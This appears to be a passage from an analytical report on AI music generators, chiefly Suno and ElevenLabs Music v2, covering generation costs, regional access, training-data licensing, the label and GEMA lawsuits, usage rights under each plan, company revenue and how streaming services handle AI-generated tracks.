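Fussier users can use up a paid plan too. CostBench's *All Suno Plans & Pricing* assumes 20 to 30 attempts per finished song, at ten credits each, which is consistent with Suno making two versions at a time. At that rate, 20 songs need 4,000 to 6,000 credits. Suno Pro has only 2,500, and the extra 50 a day could add at most 1,450 in a 30-day month, for a total of 3,950. The hobbyist would have to buy more credits or move to Premier. CostBench has no data to support its assumption, and many people will be satisfied after far fewer attempts.

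The choice of model also affects the number of attempts. One Japanese tester, whose results Roo Knows summarizes, found about half of their v6-wild songs unusable. At that rate, a user would need about two attempts to get one usable song, whether or not they liked it. Roo Knows also reports, without confirmation from Suno, that Max Mode doubles the credits used per song, which would cut a Pro subscriber's 25 attempts to 12 or 13.

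### A hundred three-minute songs for a developer

Now suppose a developer needs 100 three-minute songs for a game. At the price reported in May, ElevenLabs' API would charge:

100 × 3 × $0.15 = $45

This assumes that every song is good enough the first time. If the developer keeps one song in four, they need about 400 attempts and the bill is $180. If each attempt has an independent one-in-four chance of being kept, the number of attempts will be between about 365 and 435 roughly two-thirds of the time, so a budget of $200 would usually be enough. If the developer kept only one song in eight, the bill would be about $360.

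Section editing could save much of this money. Suppose each first attempt has one bad 20-second section and the first replacement works. If ElevenLabs charges only for the new audio, each repair costs 5 cents and the whole job costs $50. If it charges for the complete song again, the total is $90. The developer should find out which applies before building a workflow around repairs.

If one track in four is worth keeping, ElevenMusic Pro's 400 tracks a month would be enough to produce 100 good ones for $9.99 instead of $180. ElevenLabs can presumably afford this because few subscribers use their whole allowance. However, someone would have to make the songs by hand in the app and check whether the plan permits their use in a game. A product that generates music on demand for its customers needs the API.

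On Suno, downloading 100 songs would exceed the Premier plan's limit of 60. Buying the other 40 downloads at the reported price would bring the total to $149.60, so the Platinum plan would be cheaper at $120. Downloading the songs from Suno Studio could keep the cost at Premier's $30.

The open model YuE2 would take about a minute per song on an RTX 4090, judging by M-A-P's measurements, so 400 attempts would take between six and seven hours. If the card draws 450 watts throughout, that uses about three kilowatt-hours, or roughly a dollar's worth of electricity. But the card itself, at $2,000, would cost as much as about 4,400 three-minute songs from ElevenLabs' API. Buying one for a single batch of 100 isn't worthwhile unless the developer has other uses for it, but a company that generates thousands of songs a month could soon recover the cost. YuE2 may also need more or fewer attempts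 than Music v2 to produce a usable song.

### Access from Russia

ElevenLabs did not offer any of its free allowances to people in Russia. Its help page *Do you restrict access to the service and platform* already listed Russia among the blocked countries in March 2026, two months before Music v2 came out. The July version still listed Russia, along with Belarus, Crimea, and the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine, and contains no exception for free users or for ElevenMusic.

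ElevenLabs uses internet addresses to block users in Russia, and it admits that the block sometimes catches people elsewhere. Readers of the Russian-language coverage in countries such as Kazakhstan or Germany could use the free plan, which allowed five songs a day, but readers in Russia officially could not.

It is less clear whether Suno accepts users in Russia. Its pricing page mentions no blocked countries and its app has a Russian-language interface, but neither fact establishes that it does, since the page may not list every restriction and Russian speakers live in many countries. Paying would be difficult even if the site worked, because Suno charges in dollars, and Visa and Mastercard cards from Russian banks have not worked with foreign merchants since both companies suspended their Russian operations in March 2022. A reader in Russia who could open Suno in May would therefore probably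 have been limited to v4.5-all and unable to try either model that the coverage compared.

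## Training licences and what users may do with their songs

ElevenLabs describes Music v2 as "cleared for commercial use". This could mean that rights holders licensed the training data, that the company's terms let customers make money from their songs, or that customers own the copyright in their songs. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, Suno's subscribers could sell songs they made with v5, even though Universal and Sony say Suno had no permission to train on their recordings.

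A recorded song has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and they often belong to different companies. A licence from a record label therefore may not cover the composition.

### ElevenLabs' licences and its changing claim

ElevenLabs launched its first music model in August 2025 with agreements from Merlin and Kobalt. Merlin represents 30,000 independent labels and distributors, according to Kerr's *ElevenLabs and the new logic of licensed AI music*, and Kobalt is a publisher for songwriters. Merlin's members choose whether to take part in return for royalties, and a Kobalt representative quoted in ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Debuts Eleven Music with Kobalt, Merlin Backing* says its artists must also opt in, so neither deal gave ElevenLabs a whole catalogue.

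It's unclear how much of this music ElevenLabs used to train Music v2. In 2025, ElevenLabs said the two deals would let artists and songwriters help develop a later model called Eleven Music Pro, according to Music Business Worldwide. The Music v2 announcement doesn't mention Eleven Music Pro, Merlin or Kobalt. It cites Believe as an example of the industry's growing support for licensed AI music, but doesn't say that Believe supplied training data.

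The claim about training data also seems to have changed after the launch. In May, AI Musicpreneur described Music v2 as "trained only on licensed data and cleared for commercial use". Pulse 2.0's *ElevenLabs Introduces Music v2 With Advanced Genre Switching* and Dubspot's *ElevenLabs Music v2* attributed nearly the same words to the company. By November, ElevenLabs' announcement called the model "built in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers, and cleared for commercial use". Both versions end with "cleared for commercial use", so ElevenLabs probably rewrote the first half, although the early reports may have taken their wording from a separate press release.

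The November version is a weaker promise, because a company can work with labels and publishers and still train partly on unlicensed music. This doesn't mean that ElevenLabs did so. But a business that chose Music v2 because of its training data should ask for the original promise in its contract.

Independent certification could settle whether ElevenLabs had licences for the copyrighted work it trained on. Fairly Trained certifies models whose developers use no copyrighted work without a licence, and rejects those who rely on exceptions such as fair use. ElevenLabs was not on Fairly Trained's list in December 2025, but that was before Music v2 came out, and certification is voluntary, so its absence is weak evidence either way.

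The September agreement with Universal, which is suing Suno over training data, shows confidence in ElevenLabs but doesn't license Music v2. ElevenLabs says the planned fan platform will be separate from ElevenMusic and the Music API, and Mulliner says the agreement is "separate from Music v2.5". The platform will offer remixes, mashups and "personalized vocal experiences", but no further details had appeared by 19 November, according to Лубнина's (2026) column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Еще недавно это звучало бы безумно»*.

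### What Suno trained on before and after v6

According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026), Suno has admitted in court that it built its models from millions of recordings and used a program called YT-DLP to get training audio from YouTube. A leak in July gave some idea of the scale. RouteNote's *Suno hack reveals AI music training data* lists more than 113,000 hours from YouTube Music, 152,000 hours of other YouTube audio, 17,000 hours from Genius and 12,000 from Deezer.

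Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in June 2024. Warner settled in November 2025, when Suno promised to launch licensed models the following year. Suno signed deals with BMG in August 2026 and with Believe on 8 September, the day before v6 came out.

Suno's Jack Brody says the company trained v6 on different data from its earlier models and used nothing from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026). Warner chose which of its music to provide. Axios reported that Suno was only starting to add music from BMG and Believe in September. Most of the licensed music in the first version of v6 was therefore probably Warner's.

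Brody says Suno also used "user data". Suno told Music Business Worldwide that this data records which of a song's two versions people prefer and doesn't include audio they uploaded. That doesn't rule out training on songs that users generated, which Suno's terms allow, along with training on uploads. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, a statement about its training data under a California law, lists user content as a source for its models. The disclosure gives a total of more than 100 million music files and says Suno also uses synthetic (software-generated) data.

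If v6 was trained on songs made by v5, it could have indirectly picked up what v5 learned from Universal's and Sony's recordings. The disclosure covers Suno's models in general, so it doesn't establish that this happened, but the figures make it plausible. The sources in the leak add up to about 294,000 hours, or five million songs of three and a half minutes, far short of 100 million files. Generated songs could make up much of the difference, although the leak may have been incomplete and some files may be short clips.

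Universal and Sony also dispute Suno's account of v6. In their latest lawsuit, they argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). One such way would be to train it on songs generated by older models.

### The Universal and Sony lawsuits

Universal and Sony's original case against Suno, in a federal court in Boston, covers 560 recordings. In August 2026 they added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. They filed a second suit over another 60,202 recordings on 18 September, after the judge said those works belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so the second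 suit could in theory cost Suno about $9 billion, though any award would probably be much lower.

Suno's main defence is fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Suno also accuses the labels of using their copyrights to extend a monopoly.

The court hasn't ruled on fair use yet. On 30 October, Suno asked the judge to pause the second suit until he does, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The ruling could also settle whether the labels can rely on "market dilution", the theory that large numbers of AI songs harm the market for the labels' songs even if no AI song is a copy. The claim that Suno bypassed YouTube's protection might survive even if Suno wins on fair use.

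In June 2026, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* predicted an important ruling that summer. But the current schedule gives the two sides until 22 June 2027 to file motions asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, so a ruling before the second half of 2027 is unlikely.

The publisher Round Hill Music is also seeking damages from Suno that it says could exceed $1 billion, and collecting societies in Denmark and Canada have filed their own cases against the company. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists accuse Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses.

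Licensing deals can also lead to disputes over who gets paid. Brody says Suno shares revenue with its partners, who decide how to distribute it. The musicians who played on the recordings may disagree with those decisions. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements.

### The German ruling

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany, won its case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026. The case was about six compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", and two old models, v3.5 and v4.

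GEMA prompted Suno with each song's title, lyrics and musical style. It repeated the prompts between 4 and 176 times, depending on the song, and documented the closest matches, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The court decided that the matches were too long and complex to be coincidence and concluded that the models must have memorised the songs.

Suno argued that its models contain only learned patterns and that GEMA had steered them towards the originals. The second point has some merit, since the best of 176 attempts will be closer to the original than what most users get. But the prompts didn't describe the melody, harmony or rhythm, so those must have come from the model. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, this is likely to be a central issue in any appeal.

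German law lets companies copy works to analyse them if they have lawful access. The court said this exception could cover the preparation of training data, but not a model that stores the songs in a form it can reproduce. Suno couldn't rely on the exception in any case, because it had bypassed YouTube's protection.

The court also applied US law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected fair use, partly because the models could produce songs very similar to the originals. That hadn't been shown in some recent American cases where courts found fair use. American courts don't have to follow this reading of their law. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* calls the decision the first European ruling on AI training in the United States.

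The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works and to disclose the extent of its infringement. Suno must also pay damages, which the court hasn't set yet. The judgment wasn't final when it came out. Suno said it disagreed and was considering an appeal (Green, 2026, *Humans 1, AI 0*). The deadline to appeal had not yet passed on 7 September (The Freelance, 2026, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*). The ruling doesn't establish whether v6 has memorised songs, because GEMA tested only the older models.

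### Udio's closed platform

Since settling with Universal, Udio has signed deals with Warner, Merlin and Kobalt. Udio bans downloads, an approach that music companies call a "walled garden" and that Universal has promoted. Suno has resisted this approach, although it does limit downloads.

Лубнина reports that artists who agree to join Udio's new platform will apparently be paid both for training and for each track fans make from their work. Udio plans to launch the platform in 2027.

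Sony hasn't settled with Udio. According to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*, Sony is pursuing a second case in New York over thousands of recordings. The defendant is presumably Udio, since the Suno cases are in Boston.

### What each plan allows

Most of the ElevenCreative rules in the table come from ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), which ElevenLabs updated on 9 October. These terms also apply to the API, but ElevenMusic has its own. The table gives the rules as reported, so users should check the terms before releasing a song. The entry for Suno's free plan is from March, according to Sacra's *Suno uniquely grants commercial ownership*.

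| Service and plan | Commercial use | Release on streaming services |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic Free | Yes, with a credit | No |
| ElevenMusic Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ElevenCreative Free | Yes, with a credit and some exceptions, but no downloads | No |
| ElevenCreative Starter | Yes, with some exceptions | No |
| ElevenCreative Creator to Business | Yes, with some exceptions | Yes |
| Suno Free | No | No |
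| Suno Pro and Premier | Yes | Yes |
| Udio | Songs can't leave the platform | No |

The exceptions for ElevenCreative are film, television, radio and larger games, which need an enterprise contract. A game is small enough not to need one if it has earned less than $500,000 in total and its developer earned less than $1 million from all its games in the last financial year. If a game later exceeds these limits, the developer has 60 days to get a suitable plan.

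Which ElevenCreative plans a company can use also depends on its size. Plans up to Pro are for individuals only, Scale is for organizations with fewer than 10 employees, and Business is for those with fewer than 50. An agency with 50 or more employees needs an enterprise contract even for one social media advertisement.

These terms are more generous than those for Music v1. In November 2025, ElevenLabs allowed no commercial use on the free plan, and Starter customers couldn't use their songs in podcasts. However, Starter's generation limit has fallen from 30 minutes a month to 17, enough for only five three-minute songs.

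When an ElevenCreative customer moves to a more expensive plan, the new rights also apply to songs already in the account. On Suno, a user's rights to a song depend on the plan they had when they made it, so subscribing later doesn't permit commercial use of songs made on the free plan. Subscribers to either service keep their rights to existing songs if they cancel.

### Whether the user owns the copyright

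Mulliner tells ElevenMusic users that their tracks belong to them, and Brody says that Suno's paying subscribers own the music they generate. However, a company can only transfer rights that exist, and a generated song may not have copyright. Under its terms, Suno transfers its rights in a song to the subscriber but makes no promise "that any copyright will vest in any Output".

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* explains that US copyright covers only human authorship. AI Musicpreneur concludes from this that people who sell songs on ElevenLabs' marketplace don't own them. That goes a little too far for songs with human contributions. Someone who writes their own lyrics normally has copyright in those lyrics, even if a model generated the tune and the singing.

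The lack of copyright may hardly matter to a podcaster who only needs theme music. It matters more to someone who wants to build a business on a song, because they might be unable to stop a competitor from using the same tune.

### Other artists' music and watermarks

ElevenLabs' terms forbid prompts that include the name of an artist, songwriter, label or publisher, the title of a song or album, or a distinctive part of a song's lyrics. GEMA's test prompts would have broken these rules. The terms also forbid imitating a recording artist's voice in a misleading way.

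Suno blocks direct requests for music that resembles a known artist or song. It also screens uploaded audio and lyrics. According to AI Musicpreneur, Brody says Suno doesn't include artists' names in its training data. These measures make deliberate copying harder, but a model that has memorised a song could still reproduce part of it by accident.

Like ElevenLabs, Suno plans products that let fans rework music by artists who agree to it. The singer Ali Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. Ownership of reworked songs will be more complicated, and Brody says some of the rights will differ from those for original songs.

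A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that software can detect, for example to identify a song as AI-generated. Suno has committed to watermarking, and to fingerprinting, which recognises a recording by comparing it with a database. ElevenLabs says it "may" mark songs as AI-generated but doesn't guarantee a watermark. Users are responsible for disclosing that a song is AI-generated if the law or a streaming service requires it.

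### How much ElevenLabs' licences were worth

In May, ElevenLabs could offer cautious businesses clearer rights than Suno could. Sacra's *Licensed Catalogs Versus Suno* had argued in March that licensed training data helped ElevenLabs sell to brands and publishers that cared more about clear rights than about the widest range of styles. A brand that used Suno's v5 risked getting a song too close to an existing one, and a court order could have disrupted the service. Most hobbyists had much less to worry about because the record companies were suing Suno, not its users.

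The advantage was smaller than the marketing suggested, though. ElevenLabs promised "No clearance delays" in its announcement, but its terms make customers responsible for checking that a song is clear to use before they publish it. A model can also memorise a licensed song, and permission to train on that song doesn't necessarily allow a user to publish a copy of it.

Suno's September deals considerably reduced the difference between it and ElevenLabs. Suno can now claim that it trained its main models on licensed music from a major label, and ElevenLabs can't claim the same based on its agreement with Universal. ElevenLabs has also become vaguer about its training data. A cautious company might still prefer ElevenLabs, because Suno faces large claims over its older models and the labels dispute its account of v6.

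### Whether licensed data holds a model back

The usual objection to licensing is that a model trained on less music learns fewer styles. Opt-in deals could make this worse, because some genres and languages may have few artists willing to take part. Music v2 was rated lower than Suno v5 for instrumental music, which is consistent with this objection, but differences in the two companies' methods, experience and user data could also explain the gap.

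Suno v6 seems to be evidence against the objection, since it did better than v5 in the expert listening test even though Suno says it was trained without Universal's and Sony's recordings. Brody says many of the improvements in such models come from research and tuning to users' preferences, and have little to do with the training data.

This is good evidence only if Suno trained v6 on licensed music alone. If Suno also trained it on millions of songs made by older models, v6 may have benefited from the unlicensed recordings used to train those models. Even the preference data probably comes largely from people comparing the older models' songs. A new company with the same licences but none of Suno's users might not be able to build a model as good as v6.

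A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once on licensed music and once on a wider collection, and ask listeners to compare the results in many genres. Until someone does that, v6's ratings suggest only that Suno could do without new data from Universal and Sony. They don't show that a company could have reached the same quality with licensed music from the start.

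## Users, revenue and distribution

Suno gets plenty of preference data from its many users. By February 2026, more than 100 million people had tried it and 2 million were paying for it. ElevenLabs is worth several times as much as Suno, but it is mainly a speech company and doesn't appear to have published a user count for ElevenMusic.

### Suno's subscribers and ElevenLabs' revenue

Shulman announced on 25 February that Suno had 2 million paid subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Music Business Worldwide. Annual recurring revenue is current subscription income scaled up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's figure can far exceed what it has earned so far. Suno's revenue for all of 2025 was roughly $150 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Suno raises at a $5.4bn valuation*).

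Suno's February figures work out to $12.50 a month per subscriber, which implies that most subscribers have the cheaper Pro plan. About one in eight would be on Premier if everyone paid the monthly prices of $10 for Pro and $30 for Premier, or a little over one in four if everyone paid the lower annual prices.

The figure of 100 million includes everyone who has ever used Suno, even people who made one song and never came back. On a page comparing the two companies, ElevenLabs put Suno's user count at 12 million but cited no source and gave no time period. Paying customers may not stay long either. Suno reportedly told investors in a 2025 pitch deck that only about 25% of subscribers remained after 30 days.

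The table shows how both companies have grown.

| Date | Company | Valuation | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Suno | $2.45 billion | About $200 million |
| February 2026 | Suno | No new figure | $300 million |
| February 2026 | ElevenLabs | $11 billion | No figure given |
| May 2026 | ElevenLabs | No new figure | $500 million |
| June 2026 | Suno | $5.4 billion | No new figure |
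| September 2026 | ElevenLabs | $22 billion | $600 million |
| November 2026 | ElevenLabs | $33 billion, in early talks | $700 million |

When Music v2 came out, the news site Decrypt put Suno's valuation at $2.45 billion. Eight days later, Suno announced that it had raised more than $400 million at a $5.4 billion valuation, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). The latest figures for ElevenLabs are less certain. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes them to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and ElevenLabs declined to comment.

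ElevenLabs hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from music, though Decrypt described it in May as a small part. To match Suno's February figure, music would have to bring in 43% of ElevenLabs' $700 million. That seems very unlikely, since ElevenLabs' comparison page listed music as one of 14 products. A 5% share, which is only a guess, would be $35 million a year.

People create more than a million songs on ElevenMusic every month, according to *Download ElevenMusic (free) for iOS and Web App* (Roques, 2026). This is the only usage figure for ElevenMusic, and it could mean 100,000 people making ten songs each or 500,000 making two. Suno is almost certainly much busier. Even without counting its free users, if each of its 2 million subscribers made one song a month, they would make about twice as many as everyone on ElevenMusic.

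### How the models reach people

Suno sells mainly to people who make songs in its own app. *Music App Suno Nearly Quadruples Annual Recurring Revenue to $150 Million* (Palazzolo) reports that its revenue comes from app subscriptions. *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion* (Goldman, 2026) describes uses such as birthday songs and songs based on group chats. Suno also cites hospice patients who leave songs for their families. This spring, a trend of turning message threads into songs helped Suno reach first place in the App Store's music category in dozens of countries.

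Most of these songs need an audience of only a few people. In *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter* (Lazarus, 2026), Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, one of Suno's investors, argues that the company's real business is a new habit of making music for yourself. She has an interest in believing this. Goldman is impressed by the technology but isn't sure that enough people will make it a daily habit, and the reported 25% retention supports her doubt. Subscribers can be happy with a song and still cancel because they only needed it for one event, such as a wedding.

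ElevenLabs reaches people through its own app and through other companies' products. Its customers include Splice, which sells samples and tools to music producers, and Picsart, a photo and video editing app, so someone may use Music v2 without opening an ElevenLabs product. According to White, the model can also automatically write music to fit a video in ElevenCreative. The figure of a million songs a month on ElevenMusic excludes music made in ElevenCreative or in other companies' products.

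Google has the easiest route to a large audience. It put Lyria in the Gemini app, which passed one billion monthly users by October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. Most of them probably use Gemini for other things, but if 1% made a song in a given month, that would be 10 million people, close to the 12 million users that ElevenLabs attributed to Suno. Gemini users don't have to install a separate music app, so someone who wants a short birthday song may never compare Suno with ElevenMusic.

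### From the generator to a streaming service

Users can publish songs inside the generator's own app. ElevenMusic has charts, playlists and artist pages, and can save finished tracks directly to SoundCloud. To release a song on services such as Spotify and Deezer, an independent musician normally needs a plan that permits this, a downloaded file and a distributor willing to deliver it.

The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on deliveries of AI-generated music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Deezer detected over 42 million such tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, an average of about 69,000 a day, so the daily number has grown.

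AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically meaning that someone used software to play tracks and collect royalties. If the 85% still applies, genuine streams of AI tracks make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Comparing this with AI tracks' share of uploads is a little unfair, because any new track competes with decades of older music. A comparison with human-made tracks uploaded on the same day would be better, but Deezer doesn't give one. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it gains from drawing attention to the problem.

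Deezer treats a track that it identifies as fully AI-generated as follows:

- It labels the track, so listeners know how it was made.
- It keeps the track out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists.
- It leaves out any fraudulent streams when it calculates royalties.
- By the end of 2026, it will let users hide AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from their search results.

For a new artist, losing recommendations is probably the most serious of these, because hardly anyone searches for a name they have never heard. An AI song on Deezer has to reach listeners another way, such as through a TikTok video or the musician's own followers. The search setting could keep some of those people from finding the song too. In a 2025 Ipsos survey commissioned by Deezer, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, though fewer will probably change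 the setting.

The label matters because many listeners can't hear the difference. In the same survey, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song. If passing meant identifying all three correctly, that's worse than random guessing, which would succeed about one time in eight. The choice of songs or a "don't know" option may have lowered the score. The result is still consistent with this year's survey, summarized in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). In it, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data suggests that 57% of people have some. 80% of respondents also wanted labels on all AI music, including songs made only partly with AI.

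Musicians who choose ElevenLabs over Suno are unlikely to avoid Deezer's AI label. Deezer names Suno, Udio and Riffusion as generators it can detect and doesn't mention ElevenLabs. But it says it can add detection for almost any generator if it has examples of the output, and that its system is getting better at recognizing music from generators it wasn't trained on. A musician who sings over a generated backing track might avoid the label, since Deezer's measures cover only fully AI-generated music, but the announcement doesn't define what counts as fully AI-generated.

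In July, Deezer also announced plans to remove tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for several months, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026). In October, however, it still described removing AI content, or stopping payments for it, as a possible future step. For now, genuine streams of an AI song apparently still earn royalties.

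Spotify is more permissive, at least under the rules it announced in September 2025. It allows AI-generated songs and doesn't exclude them from recommendations just for being AI-generated. It removes unauthorized imitations of artists' voices, and it planned a filter to stop recommending spam, such as mass uploads and duplicates. Song credits can show where an artist used AI, but Spotify relies on the artist's label or distributor to disclose this. In October 2026, Deezer said it was still the only streaming service that explicitly tags AI music. Under Spotify's 2025 rules, a musician with one carefully made AI song has a much better chance of being recommended there than on Deezer. Those rules may have changed, so they are worth checking before a release.

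Suno's download limits probably won't reduce total uploads much. With 2 million subscribers and at least 20 downloads each, Suno's customers could still save 40 million songs a month, about 15 times the number of AI tracks that Deezer receives. The limits mainly affect people who upload hundreds of songs from one account, and hardly affect a musician who releases an album a year.

### Where ElevenLabs and Suno compete

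Before Music v2, ElevenLabs described itself and Suno as "different products with limited overlap" on a comparison page that was online by March 2026. It called Suno the stronger music generator and recommended it to anyone whose main need was music, including non-musicians who wanted a complete song from a prompt. ElevenLabs' own ideal customer was a creator or developer who needed music along with speech, dubbing or sound effects.

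Companies rarely send customers to a competitor, so this is good evidence of how ElevenLabs saw its music model at the time. But the page was still marketing, because someone who searched for Suno could land on it and discover 13 other ElevenLabs products. The press already treated the two more as rivals. Music Business Worldwide, for example, titled an article *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival Eleven Music, raises $500m at $11bn valuation*.

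The earlier page had sent people who wanted to create a full song to Suno, but by November ElevenLabs was recommending ElevenMusic, which White calls "the place to start" for them. The two companies now compete directly for hobbyist songwriters at almost the same price, although Suno started with far more of them.

ElevenLabs and Suno compete much less for developers. According to the comparison page, Suno had no official API, so a game studio that wanted to generate music during play couldn't properly build on it. If that is still true, ElevenLabs competes for these customers mainly with Google and other companies that offer an API, and Suno's higher ratings make little difference.

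A YouTuber who needs one background track could subscribe to either Suno or ElevenCreative, and might prefer Suno for its instrumental music. An advertising team that also needs a voiceover in six languages has a good reason to choose ElevenCreative, even if Suno's tune would be slightly better. Splice's customers may use ElevenLabs' model without having chosen it.

Bond Capital and Lightspeed have invested in both ElevenLabs and Suno. They may be hedging, but they probably don't expect either company to put the other out of business.

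ElevenLabs and Suno could overlap more in products for fans. ElevenLabs is building its remix platform with Universal. Suno's Jack Brody, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), says Suno's partnerships are meant more to create new products with the industry and its artists than to acquire training data. Fans will probably choose between such services based on which artists take part, and the quality of the model may matter less.

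Spotify is a difficult competitor for both Suno and ElevenLabs. It made its own deal with Universal in May to let subscribers create AI covers and remixes. It plans to launch the tool in early 2027 and is considering a price of $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). That is about half the price of Suno Pro or ElevenMusic Pro, and Spotify can offer the tool in the app where people already listen to the original songs.
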